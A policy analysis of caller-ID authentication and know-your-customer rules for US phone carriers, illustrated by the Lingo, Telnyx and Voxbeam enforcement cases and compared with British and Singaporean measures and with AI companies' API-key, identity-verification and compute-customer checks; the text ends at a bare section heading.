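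Lingo had some reason to trust Life, which had been its customer for 16 years with steady traffic and which Lingo had looked into before. The standard also lists a "business agreement" as one way to establish a customer's right to a number. The FCC answered that a blanket form with no evidence behind it shifts the whole duty to verify that right onto the customer. That seems right, since Life was at least two steps away from the person who wanted to use the number, and nobody at Lingo had asked about that number.

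In May 2024 the FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had individually verified. The law allowed up to $24,496 per violation, so the proposal was about 4% of the maximum. Just before the notice came out, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life showing the same number. The FCC had no time to check the extra calls, so it left them out.

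The case was settled in August 2024, in an FCC order also titled *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). Lingo paid $1 million, half the proposed sum, admitted the facts about how it had signed the calls, and agreed to appoint a compliance officer and rewrite its procedures. It may now give a call an A only if it assigned the caller's number itself, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), and it must file compliance reports until August 2027. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department in December.

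Lingo did not admit to breaking any rule, and said afterwards that it still believed it had complied. The trade site Commsrisk was scathing about the settlement. *US Experience Proves You Cannot Authenticate Calls Without Authenticating Customers First*, by its editor Eric Priezkalns, compares a signature to a tamper-proof "quality assured" label on a box that nobody has looked inside. It also quotes the telecom lawyer Jonathan Marashlian, who complained that the settlement gave other carriers little idea of what checks would have been enough.

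Priezkalns is right that the checks matter more than the label. Even a correct label might not have stopped these calls. Lingo knew its direct customer but had no proof that the customer had the right to use the number, so it should have labeled the calls B. The FCC argued that the A label made other carriers less likely to block the calls or mark them as suspicious. That is plausible, though carriers deliver many calls with a B every day. Also, more than 5,600 of the calls were not among Lingo's 3,978. Lingo might have stopped Kramer by asking why Life's client wanted to show a stranger's number, but that is a customer check, not part of caller ID authentication.

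### Tightening the rules for signing

The FCC has since tried to make each signature identify the right company. Carriers could previously let an outside firm sign calls with the firm's own certificate, so a terminating provider might see the name of a software vendor instead of the carrier that had accepted the customer. A rule adopted on 21 November 2024 and in force since September 2025 still lets an outside firm do the technical work. But the carrier must choose the attestation level (A, B or C) itself, and the signature must use the carrier's own certificate.

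This rule led more carriers to get authorized. STI-GA added a little over 100 authorized carriers in 2024 and more than 550 in 2025, most of the latter between June and the end of September. That brought the total above 1,900. Many of the new carriers had presumably been signing under somebody else's name. The total is still small compared with the 10,872 companies in the Robocall Mitigation Database, although many of those have no network of their own and so no duty to sign.

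Revoking credentials has proved harder than issuing them. In 2025 iconectiv revoked the credentials of 99 carriers for unpaid fees and another 99 for failing to supply revenue data, and it later reinstated 60 of them. Seven carriers lost theirs after the FCC deleted their entries from the database. STI-GA has told the FCC that it has never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative, except when carriers failed to pay or file their data. When others complained about a carrier's false attestations, the carrier either corrected the problem before losing its credential or got the credential back afterwards. As far as the FCC knows, STI-GA has never suspended a certification authority.

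STI-GA has a case for being careful about revoking credentials. When the FCC ordered more than 2,000 deficient entries removed from the database in December 2024, STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among its own carriers. Several of these had a second valid entry or refiled quickly, so revoking their credentials at once would have hurt lawful businesses. Still, STI-GA has odd priorities, since it reliably expels carriers for missing a payment but almost never for lying about calls. Its members are the carriers, which pay for the system and sit on its board.

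In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the conditions for A, B and C into its own rules and tying A and B to its requirements that carriers know their customers and upstream carriers. A general promise like Life's would no longer be enough to show a verified association with a number. The carrier would need to have assigned the number itself, or its customer would need to be another phone company, such as a reseller, that presents a "delegate certificate", a digital permit issued by the carrier that did assign it. The FCC is asking whether other businesses should be able to use these certificates too, which would let an honest company that gets its numbers from another carrier earn an A.

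The proposal would also ban deliberately choosing too high or too low an attestation level, and selling higher levels to customers who buy other products. STI-GA would have to vet applicants properly, take information from the Industry Traceback Group, and report to the FCC every quarter on complaints and revocations. The FCC is asking whether ten business days is fast enough to act on evidence against a carrier. That is probably too slow for a company that can originate a million calls in an afternoon.

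The FCC asks whether better standards would justify forbidding carriers to block calls with an A attestation. That rule would protect honest callers from mistakes by blocking software, but it would also make a false A far more valuable than it is today.

### Why Britain chose a different check

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, considered a similar signing system and decided in February 2024 not to go ahead for the time being. *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (Ofcom, 2024) accepts that authentication could prevent some scam calls but gives three reasons for waiting. Foreign carriers don't have to follow British rules, so calls from abroad would mostly arrive with the equivalent of a C. The system could not by itself distinguish between a Briton phoning home from Spain and a fraudster showing a British mobile number. It would also be slow,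 complex and expensive to build, while other measures might work sooner.

Those other measures rely on a simpler idea. A call from abroad that shows a British landline number is suspicious, and the first British carrier to handle it can see this without relying on anyone's signature. Ofcom expects carriers to block most such calls. Mobile numbers are more difficult because people travel with their phones. In July 2026 Ofcom decided that carriers should hide the number on any call from abroad that shows a British mobile number they cannot verify, and its *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) sets a deadline of 15 July 2027.

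In Ofcom's own survey in February 2026, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from a British mobile number they didn't recognize, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unfamiliar foreign one. If people behave as they say, hiding a British mobile number would cut a fraudster's chance of an answer by a little under a third. Some calls home from honest travellers will also show up as withheld.

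Britain has not solved the problem either. Major carriers block about 1% of all calls entering their networks as suspected scam or nuisance calls, yet 37% of phone users in a 2026 survey reported a suspicious call in the previous three months. Ofcom says its rules have made it harder for callers abroad to spoof landlines and well-known organizations, but a survey of suspicious calls does not measure how many frauds the rules prevented. These checks also do not stop a fraudster who uses a real British number, and STIR/SHAKEN would not either.

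### A central list of names in Singapore

Singapore went further in one narrow area, text messages that show a sender's name instead of a number. For years, almost anybody could send texts under almost any name. After fraudsters posing as OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, stole from hundreds of its customers in late 2021, the government set up a central registry of sender names. Since the end of January 2023, every organization that texts Singapore phones under a name has had to register that name with its business registration number. Messages with unregistered names arrive labelled "Likely-SCAM".

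Under the registry, every carrier checks sender names against one official list of who owns them, instead of vouching for its own customers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The registry was still voluntary and only a few months old at the time. Banks also stopped putting clickable links in their messages in the same period, and the comparison starts at the peak of the OCBC fraud. The registry accounts for some of the drop, but nobody can say how much.

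This kind of register is much easier to keep for names than for phone numbers. Only a few thousand organizations need a sender name, while the United States has 471 million retail phone connections. People and companies also often move their numbers between carriers. Still, the FCC has asked whether a central database of numbers could help carriers check who has the right to use them.

### What an API key proves

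Like a phone carrier, an AI company has to work out who is behind each request, but its job is simpler in one respect. It issues the API key, receives the request and checks the key itself, so it does not depend on another company's attestation or need a national body to decide whose signature counts. If it learns that someone is misusing a key, it can cancel the key at once.

An ordinary API key is weaker proof of origin than a carrier's signature. The carrier keeps its private key to itself and each signature is valid for one call, whereas an API key is sent with every request and works for anyone who has a copy until the owner or provider cancels it. The key therefore proves only which account will be billed.

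In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft says the group collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed in public places and used them to enter the customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's. The group then allegedly bypassed the services' safety controls and sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four of the alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

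The honest customer can also lose a lot of money. Sysdig, a cloud-security firm, described a similar theft in May 2024 and estimated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, and its figure is a worst case, but it shows why customers and AI companies both want to stop this kind of misuse. The owner of a stolen key may see the charges before anyone detects the abuse.

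Fraudulent calls sometimes come from hacked systems or accounts. About 45 of the tracebacks in 2025 led to spoofed calls that carried an A attestation and came from a hacked calling platform. In 2024, providers said in about 7% of completed tracebacks that someone had broken into a customer's system or account. Some of these claims are surely true, but others may be excuses from carriers that never checked the customer. An AI company that closes an account for fraud will hear the same claim, and it will have to compare the disputed requests with the account's earlier use to judge whether to believe it.

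A stolen account is most valuable when its owner has a good reputation. A call from a hacked platform gets the A-level attestation that the platform's lawful owner earned. Likewise, a request made with a stolen key gets the same trust as the account holder's own requests. So if an AI company gives vetted customers higher limits or fewer restrictions, it also gives thieves more reason to steal from them. Spending caps, alerts about unusual use and keys that expire within hours all limit the damage, much as expiring certificates do for carriers.

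Better keys would still not identify the person using an app. An app can send the model provider a label for each of its users, and OpenAI's API has a field for this. The label can help the provider single out an abusive user without cutting off the whole app. But the provider has only the app's assurance that each label belongs to a real and distinct person, much as Lingo relied on Life Corporation's form.

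## How much do identity checks on customers achieve?

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts under invented names, and they give investigators a starting point after a fraud comes to light. They reveal much less about what a customer intends to do. Their effectiveness depends on whether anyone checks the details against another source, and US phone carriers had little guidance on that until one of them faced a fine.

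### A duty without a checklist

The FCC's 2020 rule requires an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. Carriers may choose their own measures, as long as those measures actually restrict illegal traffic. The FCC recommended caution with customers who want to place a high volume of calls, and said that carriers might have to investigate them "extensively", but it never defined how many calls count as high volume.

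Carriers had to guess what the FCC would accept, but banks, which the FCC now uses as its model, have had much clearer instructions since Congress tightened the law after the September 2001 attacks. Bank employees can tell whether they have complied. A US bank must collect a customer's name, physical address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth. It must verify these within a reasonable time after opening the account, check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists, and keep the information for five years after the account closes.

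### The Telnyx case

On the night of 6 February 2024, more than a dozen FCC employees and some of their relatives began to get recorded calls supposedly from the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. The recording greeted people by first name and invited them to press 1. Someone who pressed 1 was connected to a person who demanded $1,000 in Google gift cards to keep them out of jail for "crimes against the state".

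The calls came from two accounts at Telnyx, both in the name of MarioCop. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2025), in *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider*, Telnyx had collected a name, an email address, a physical address and an internet address for the accounts, but no phone number, and had not verified any of it independently. The physical address was a Sheraton hotel in Canada, while the internet addresses were British. The National Law Review adds that the email domain, mariocop123.com, belonged to no known business and that MarioCop paid in bitcoin that nobody could trace. (The FCC said that accepting bitcoin was not a basis for its case.)

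Telnyx noticed the first account during a routine review of new users, closed it on 7 February and told the FCC the same day. Telnyx says it blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call. In that time MarioCop placed 1,797 calls, about a hundred an hour.

A year later, on 4 February 2025, the FCC proposed fining Telnyx $4,492,500, its first proposed fine under the know-your-customer rule. That rule had no standard penalty, so the agency used the $2,500 per call from its rule against taking traffic from unregistered carriers. It said it could probably find the same violation for every customer Telnyx had signed up this way, but it declined to do so without investigating further.

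Telnyx answered that it had met or exceeded the rule. It argued that the FCC had, without fair notice, turned a duty to take effective measures into strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. The telecom lawyers at Roth Jackson also thought the rule too vague to enforce this way, since the case was the first real guidance the industry had received. Another law firm, HWG, concluded that carriers can't accept a customer's details without checking them, and that blocking bad calls quickly will not excuse a weak check at sign-up.

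The complaint about vagueness is fair, but a carrier didn't need a checklist to question why a customer who said they were staying at a hotel in Toronto was connecting from Edinburgh. Telnyx's description of the culprit as "sophisticated" is overstated, given that they registered as MarioCop. The FCC also pointed to specific discrepancies that Telnyx had missed, so this fell short of strict liability.

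Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented for a different reason. He believed that *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the right to a jury trial, barred him from voting for any FCC fine.

The case was still pending a year after the notice, when Telnyx (2026) described it in a Supreme Court brief about the FCC's power to impose fines. The company said it had lost a significant number of customers. The Industry Traceback Group had suspended it for about a year, and the FCC had listed it among "bad actors" in a rulemaking document and refused to remove the label. Despite subpoenas and Telnyx's cooperation, the FCC never found out who MarioCop was. Other carriers may conclude that it is better not to report such calls, since Telnyx reported them and lost business without a ruling, while the caller went unpunished.

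Eric Priezkalns makes a broader objection in Commsrisk's *‘Wrongful’ Proposed $4.5mn Robocall Fine Slammed by Telnyx CEO*, which is that without a common standard, Telnyx could not know whether its checks were stricter or weaker than its rivals'. If they were stricter, it would lose revenue and the same calls would start on another network, because career criminals try one carrier after another under new names. Priezkalns has a stake in the matter because he has drafted a code of conduct himself, but he is right that one carrier's careful checks mostly protect its own network.

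### What the FCC proposed in April 2026

The FCC (2026) asked for comment on its proposal of 30 April 2026, which would replace the guesswork with a list of requirements. A carrier would have to complete them before letting a customer make calls.

| | Every new or renewing customer | Added for high-volume customers |
|---|---|---|
| Details to collect | Name, physical address, government-issued ID number, an alternate phone number | Intended use of the service, the internet address from which each call will come |
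| Proof to obtain | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, confirmation that the phone number works, outside records of the address, signs of a real business such as a website or shop |

Carriers would keep all this for four years after the customer leaves, which matches the time the FCC has to act on spoofing and intentional robocall violations. The agency also proposed a standard fine of $2,500 per call for breaking the rule.

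The FCC lists red flags that should lead a carrier to look more closely, including a virtual office or an unrelated commercial building as the address, a brand-new website or email address, no registration in the state where the company says it is, and payment in cryptocurrency. MarioCop would have raised at least three of these flags. Other warning signs appear only later, such as a US company's calls starting to arrive from a foreign internet address, or a dormant account suddenly sending large volumes of calls. The FCC asks whether these later signs should force a carrier to verify the customer again, or whether an annual check would be better.

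It also asks about a safe harbor, a promise not to punish carriers that meet a stated baseline. This would address Telnyx's complaint about fair notice, but it would also protect a carrier that fills in the forms without learning anything from them, as Lingo Telecom did with its one-page certificate. One version would cover carriers that use an accredited outside firm, and another would cover those with "effective" AI or other automated systems for spotting bad customers. The second version is close to circular, because a carrier finds out that its software wasn't effective only after the bad calls have gone out.

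The Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, wanted carriers to be allowed to rely on checks someone else had already made. The FCC declined to allow this for now because it could open a loophole.

The customer checks remain a proposal, and comments on it closed on 27 July 2026. The new rules that Telecompaper reports, on internet-phone companies' access to phone numbers, are a separate measure.

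### What the states want, and the trouble with shell companies

Fifty attorneys general of US states and territories supported the plan, but they think a name, an address and an ID number are not enough to recognize a malicious caller in advance (State Attorneys General, 2026). They want carriers to ask business customers who owns 10% or more of the company, what their callers will say, and whether another carrier has ever cut them off. They also want carriers to call every contact number and be wary of businesses that use free email addresses.

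They oppose any exemption for small carriers, which in their experience have often let illegal calls in. With an exemption, fraudsters would also know which carriers to use. The FCC expects the extra cost to be minimal because many carriers already make such checks, but the cost will fall mainly on the carriers that don't. Phone companies' trade groups, such as INCOMPAS, would rather choose their own measures, and WISPA, which represents smaller internet providers, raised concerns about the burden on its members.

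The attorneys general also report a growing trade in "aged" companies. Somebody registers a company, leaves it inactive for a few years and then sells it, so that a new operation appears to have a long history. A carrier that checks the state register will find an accurate record of a company founded years ago and in good standing.

Eight states sued John Spiller and others over billions of illegal robocalls, and he accepted a court order that barred him from the robocall business. The states later found that he had started at least four more companies, at least two of which sent or routed illegal robocalls. One company named his stepfather, who had no experience in telecoms, as its officer and owner, but Spiller ran it from day to day and could sign on its bank account.

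The attorneys general believe that stricter checks would probably have stopped him. That seems right for the companies in his own name, since a search for court judgments would have found the order. Checks seem less likely to have caught the stepfather's company, because the stepfather was a real man, presumably with a genuine ID, and would have passed a document check. Even the question about 10% owners would have produced the stepfather's name. A carrier would have had to ask who controlled the bank account, or why a newcomer to the industry wanted to send so many calls, and then doubt the answer.

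Honest businesses raise red flags too. A plumber who works from home and uses a Gmail address, for example, raises two. Suppose again that one applicant in fifty is dishonest, and that the flags catch eight in ten of the dishonest applicants but also one in ten of the honest ones. Among 1,000 applicants, the flags would pick out 16 fraudsters and 98 honest customers. These rates are invented, but whenever fraudsters are rare, honest customers will tend to outnumber them among those flagged. Refusing service because of a flag is therefore harmful, but flags are useful as a reason to ask more questions, which is mainly how both the FCC and the attorneys general treat them.

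### Burner phones and people without papers

The public argument was about whether people could still buy phones anonymously. Cox (2026) pointed out in *FCC Wants to Kill Burner Phones* that the FCC's wording covers anyone who buys or renews phone service, so it could end the sale of prepaid phones without ID. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the plan to the phone registration that authoritarian countries require, according to *The FCC wants to make burner phones illegal* (Toohey, 2026). By mid-July, privacy groups were calling the plan misguided, as Stan (2026) reported in *An FCC plan could end anonymous burner phones in the US*.

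Supporters and critics of the proposal were partly talking about different customers. The attorneys general, who supported it, thought it was about business accounts and left the question of individual consumers for later. The critics thought it covered individuals too, which fits the text better, since it refers to "any new and renewing customer" and includes extensive questions about prepaid SIM cards.

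The FCC's plan could make it harder for survivors of domestic abuse to get or keep a phone safely, according to groups that help them (Sood, 2026, *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*). A woman who has just left a partner who controls her old phone may have no safe number to give as the "alternate telephone number" in the proposal. The FCC also asks whether to reject P.O. boxes as addresses, although many states give survivors that kind of substitute address so that nobody can find them. Homeless people would have similar trouble.

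Privacy advocate Jameson Lopp argues in *A Call to Action* (2026) that the rules would put millions of innocent people into identity databases while determined criminals evaded the rules. Carriers have not guarded such data well. When hackers broke into T-Mobile in 2021, they stole more than 40 million records of former customers and people who had only applied for credit, many with Social Security numbers. Requiring carriers to keep records for four years after a customer leaves would add to the data they hold on former customers.

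There is also little evidence that registering every phone user reduces crime. Many countries require registration, but the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, said in 2016 that it knew of no empirical evidence that it directly reduces crime. Operators pay for registration, so they have a reason to doubt its value, but governments that wanted the policy had a strong incentive to produce such evidence.

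### What AI companies ask for

AI companies have introduced identity checks, mostly for selected customers, although no general rule required them. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring "organization verification" from API customers who wanted its most advanced models. Someone at the organization had to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

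This check shows that a person with an ID is responsible for the account, but not that the organization is real or what it does. The 90-day limit may be more useful, because a person with one genuine ID can verify only about four organizations a year, however many names he invents. Under the sign-up process Telnyx used, by contrast, MarioCop could open a second account as easily as the first.

Anthropic introduced ID checks for some users of its model Claude in April 2026. An outside firm, Persona, asks them for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie when they want certain capabilities or when Anthropic is checking the integrity of accounts. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. This rule is aimed at those firms' subsidiaries abroad, and enforcing it depends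 on the same ownership questions that the attorneys general want carriers to ask.

The most interesting identity checks give verified customers more access. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank's own security team. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, launched in February 2026, let security workers verify their identity and get fewer refusals. OpenAI's automated systems could route risky-looking requests to a less capable model, and customers flagged by mistake could regain full access by verifying. Anthropic opened a similar program for security professionals that April. Both companies had already made exceptions for vetted biologists whose legitimate work triggered the filters against biological weapons.

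Google has relied more on making people apply for access to particular tools. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, only to selected organizations and researchers. Scientists who want the files for AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, must apply and promise not to use them commercially. The non-commercial restriction has at least as much to do with business as with safety.

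Vetted access gives honest customers a reason to cooperate, because a security tester who shows her ID gets a better tool, while a phone customer who shows his under the FCC's plan gets the same service as before. People who would rather stay anonymous can also keep using the ordinary model. However, the company must judge a person's occupation as well as her identity, and an independent researcher has less proof of occupation than a bank's security team. Researchers in countries where the company does not accept IDs may be unable to get access.

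### Customers who rent chips

Compute providers came close to having a legal duty to check customers' identities. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and any beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an account. Companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would have had to ask all their customers to find out which ones were foreign.

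The Commerce Department's proposal grew out of two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 was about foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Under the proposal, a cloud company with a good enough program against abuse could ask for an exemption from the identity checks, an option that resembles the FCC's safe harbor.

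President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty. The 2021 order remained in force, but by the end of 2025 Commerce had not finalized the proposed rule.

The researchers Egan and Heim had proposed something narrower in 2023. They wanted compute providers to identify only the customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them, and report high-risk cases to the government. One of their reasons was that a company barred by export controls from buying advanced chips could still rent them over the internet. Heim and colleagues built on this idea in 2024, proposing that cloud companies also verify what their biggest customers were doing.

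Biden's order set its threshold for reporting at 10^26 computing operations. An H100, the standard Nvidia training chip at the time, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs around $140 million. Nobody spends that much through an anonymous sign-up page, and checking the identity of such a large customer costs very little in comparison. A rule that covers a few dozen companies also raises few privacy concerns and avoids most of the other objections to phone registration.

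The threshold is the weak point. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. A customer could also split the work between several cloud companies so that each job falls below the threshold. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also miss criminals who use a finished open-weight model to write scam letters, because that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power. Commerce's broader identity check would have covered those criminals if they were foreign, but it would also have meant questioning everyone who rents a small server.

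### Do risk tiers answer the objections?

The obvious compromise is to require little identification from most customers and much more from the few who could do serious damage. This works fairly well for phone calls, because robocall fraud depends on volume, and a person with one prepaid phone cannot place a million calls in an afternoon. Criminals do use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards at once, but they have to get the cards somewhere, and a shop can ask for ID from someone buying two hundred cards without asking someone buying one. A survivor of abuse could therefore still have an anonymous phone.

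The attorneys general oppose tiers for business customers. They find it "puzzling" that carriers claim not to know who counts as high-volume, since the same carriers have a separate, higher price list for short calls in bulk. They also note that a customer's business can change after sign-up. A hard limit on calls would deal with both problems better than a label. If Telnyx had held unverified accounts to 100 calls a day, MarioCop's two accounts could have placed at most 400 calls over the two days, instead of 1,797, whatever the account holders had told Telnyx about their plans.

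Limits per account are only as effective as the check that stops one person from opening many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's outputs, in more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for student accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that the companies had used most.

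False documents weaken that check. In February 2024, Joseph Cox of 404 Media tried a website that sold realistic pictures of fake IDs for $15 each, and one of them got him through the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. At that price, fake IDs for 24,000 accounts would cost $360,000, which might deter a spammer but not a large company. Requiring a live selfie or comparing the ID with government records makes fraud more expensive. But selfies add faces to the documents being collected, and this data can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official ID to photograph.

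AI companies can also require ID only for certain capabilities, as they do with hacking and biology. This spares most customers an ID check and keeps the number of stored documents small, but it does little about fraud. A fraudster who wants fifty letters pretending to be from a bank needs no special capability and hardly any volume, so a provider that wanted to check his ID would have to check everyone's.

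## How do regulators deal with resellers that hide the real customer?

US regulators deal with resellers mainly by making each carrier responsible for the company that hands it calls. A carrier may accept calls only from companies on a public register, and it must take reasonable steps to know those companies. Both duties cover only the company that passes calls directly to the carrier, so a fraudster can get around them by routing calls through an additional company.

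Customer checks fail here because each firm knows only its direct customer. Suppose the man who pretends to be from the bank buys phone service from a small reseller, which buys from a wholesaler, which buys from the originating provider. The originating provider can confirm that the wholesaler's address, owners and bank account are genuine without learning anything about the man. Only the reseller has dealt with him, and he presumably chose it because it asked few questions. Similarly, in the case of the fake Biden calls, Lingo Telecom knew Life Corporation but had no dealings with Steve Kramer.

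### The register

The FCC created the Robocall Mitigation Database in October 2020. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026), which proposes a fine against a wholesaler called Voxbeam, describes how the filing requirement expanded. Companies that sell phone service to the public had to file by the end of June 2021. The FCC added gateway providers in 2022 and the remaining intermediate carriers in 2023, so every domestic carrier must now file. In its filing, a company names the people who run it and its affiliates, states whether it signs its calls, describes how it vets customers and keeps out illegal traffic, and commits to answering traceback requests within 24 hours.

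Downstream carriers enforce the register. They must refuse calls that come directly from an unlisted domestic carrier, and the standard fine is $2,500 for each call they wrongly accept. The FCC does not require foreign carriers to file, but US carriers may take calls showing American numbers directly from a foreign carrier only if it is on the register.

The word "directly" leaves a large gap. An unlisted carrier can sell its calls to a listed one, and the next carrier on the route will accept them because the listed carrier has a valid entry.

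### Voxbeam and the dormant customer

Voxbeam, based in Orlando, Florida, carries calls for other phone companies. Its case began in July 2024, when a bank complained to the FCC that strangers were calling its customers, some of whom lost money. The caller ID showed the fraud-reporting number from the back of the customers' debit cards. Investigators traced one suspect call to Axfone, a Czech phone company that has never been on the register. Axfone gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry". The FCC tried to serve a subpoena at the New York address on Axfone's website but was unable to.

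Axfone had been a Voxbeam customer since 2012 but placed no calls through it from November 2018 until 31 March 2025, when it started again. In three days, Voxbeam passed 60,873 of Axfone's calls to US numbers. The calls showed more than 2,800 different caller IDs, many of them numbers belonging to large banks such as Chase and Bank of America. Voxbeam admitted that it had not checked whether Axfone was on the register. It said that accounts with no traffic did not appear on the reports it used to request information from customers.

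The traceback group contacted Voxbeam on the evening of 2 April, and about 12 hours later Voxbeam cut off Axfone's calls to the United States. Voxbeam says it then blocked more than 200,000 further attempts. The FCC verified 2,250 of the calls that had got through and multiplied them by $2,500, for a total of $5,625,000. It took off 20% because Voxbeam had acted quickly, and proposed a fine of $4.5 million. Telnyx got no such discount a year earlier, although it had found and reported its bad account itself.

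This rule is much fairer to carriers than the vague duty in the Telnyx case. A carrier can download the register or have its software look up each neighbor, and Voxbeam says it now rejects calls from any source without a valid entry. The FCC says a check would have kept all 60,873 calls from reaching Americans. That is probably too optimistic, because the people behind the calls could have tried another gateway provider. Axfone could also have filed an entry and passed Voxbeam's check.

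### False entries and new names

Some entries are false. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, the TransNexus summary of what the Industry Traceback Group told the FCC, mentions filings under the stolen identities of real carriers and other companies. The group's report on 2024 had already described impostors who registered web domains resembling those of real carriers, probably to get past the checks of companies they wanted to connect to. These impostors turned up most often behind calls impersonating government agencies, utilities and banks.

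The FCC is also looking into "dummy filings", entries prepared in advance so that a bad actor can start sending calls quickly. It has accused one company, Mexico IP Phone, of applying for phone numbers with a forged FCC document, according to Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*.

Tracebacks keep turning up carriers that the Industry Traceback Group has not identified before. In 2024, these made up 39% of the 714 carriers the group identified. TransNexus reports that tracebacks in 2025 found an average of 30 or more new carriers a month. But a carrier that is new to tracebacks may have been in business for years, and some honest carriers will appear only because a bad call crossed their network. The number of new carriers also depends on how many calls the group traces.

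Still, other evidence suggests that the same people come back under new names. The traceback group has told the FCC about clusters of carriers that seem to be one business operating under several names. John Spiller returned with new companies after regulators punished him, and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, complained to the FCC that operators do this.

False register entries may also distort the record of where calls come from. About half of tracebacks ended at a foreign origin in 2020, compared with fewer than 10% in 2025. But the group relies on carriers to report their own location, partly through their register entries, and most of the new carriers listed themselves as being in the United States. Some fraud may have moved there, but it seems at least as likely that foreign operators have learned to register as American companies because that attracts less suspicion.

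### Twenty-five carriers

New carriers keep arriving, which seems to conflict with the ZipDX finding that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls. If so few companies are responsible, it is unclear why other carriers don't stop taking their calls.

The 80% figure is plausible, but it covers only calls that ZipDX analyzed, not the whole network. The FCC cites it in a footnote without saying how many calls there were or how ZipDX collected them. A sample that catches mass robocalls could easily miss scammers who dial a few chosen victims by hand, and those scammers may use other carriers. Frankel, who runs ZipDX, also campaigns for stricter duties on carriers, and a short list of culprits supports his case.

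The two findings can also both be true. A few dozen carriers may handle most illegal calls at any one time, while their names keep changing. A fixed blocklist would then soon be out of date, and carriers would need to recognize the next company run by the same people, which is what much of the FCC's latest proposal is about.

### What carriers would have to know about each other

The current know-your-upstream-provider rule requires carriers to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that an upstream carrier isn't sending a high volume of illegal traffic. Each carrier decides what those steps are. The FCC's May 2026 proposal would set five minimum requirements and extend the duty to every illegal call by dropping the reference to high volume.

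| Duty | What the carrier would do |
|---|---|
| Collect information | Obtain the upstream carrier's current and former names, a real business address, payment and bank details, formation records, the names of everyone who owns 10% or more, and whether another carrier has refused or dropped it |
| Review compliance | Read its register entry, confirm that it has a credential for signing calls, and look for enforcement actions and national-security listings |
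| Verify | Speak to an owner or manager, test the contact details, and look for copied websites, fake staff photos and similarities to other carriers |
| Monitor | Analyze its calls continuously and keep checking its legal standing |
| Respond | Refuse or end service if the company does not seem genuine or is likely to send illegal calls |

Carriers would do this before signing or renewing a contract and whenever they learned something worrying. They would also have six months after the rules took effect to check their existing upstream carriers, which should catch accounts like Axfone's.

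The FCC admits that these requirements are stricter than its plans for ordinary customers. It argues that they are more feasible because the register lists only 10,872 carriers, while the country has 471 million retail phone connections. Each carrier also takes calls directly from only a small share of the registered carriers. Upstream carriers could prepare one set of documents and send it to every company they deal with.

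This argument is convincing about the workload. Checking a carrier's owners, finances and past investigations takes much longer than checking a driver's license, but it is hard to imagine it taking 43,000 times longer. Carriers also have a strong reason to answer questions, since other carriers will refuse their calls if they don't. But the comparison leaves out the fact that a genuine carrier can have customers who commit fraud. The FCC therefore wants carriers to find out whether an upstream company actually vets its own customers and suppliers, rather than rely on a general promise in the contract. It concedes that it doesn't know how easily they can do this.

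The carriers that kept accepting SK Teleco's scam calls after repeated tracebacks already knew where the calls came from, so collecting the names of its owners would have added little. In cases like this, the duty to respond matters most, but its timing is the weakest part of the FCC's proposal. The FCC asks whether carriers should have up to 30 days to evaluate evidence and act, and it would also require them to give five business days' notice before ending service. A listed carrier sending calls at Axfone's rate of about 20,000 a day could place another 100,000 during the notice period alone. ZipDX suggested a 72-hour limit for resolving a problem. The FCC also asks whether carriers should be allowed to block particular calls based on their evaluations, which would help.

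Acting quickly also creates a risk that a large carrier will use its new duty as an excuse to cut off a smaller competitor. The FCC would require the decision to be "objectively reasonable" and would protect carriers that meet that standard from liability. It believes that carriers can settle disputes among themselves, but asks whether they need a formal way to appeal. A small company that loses its only route to the phone network may go out of business before it can win a dispute.

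### Reselling phone numbers

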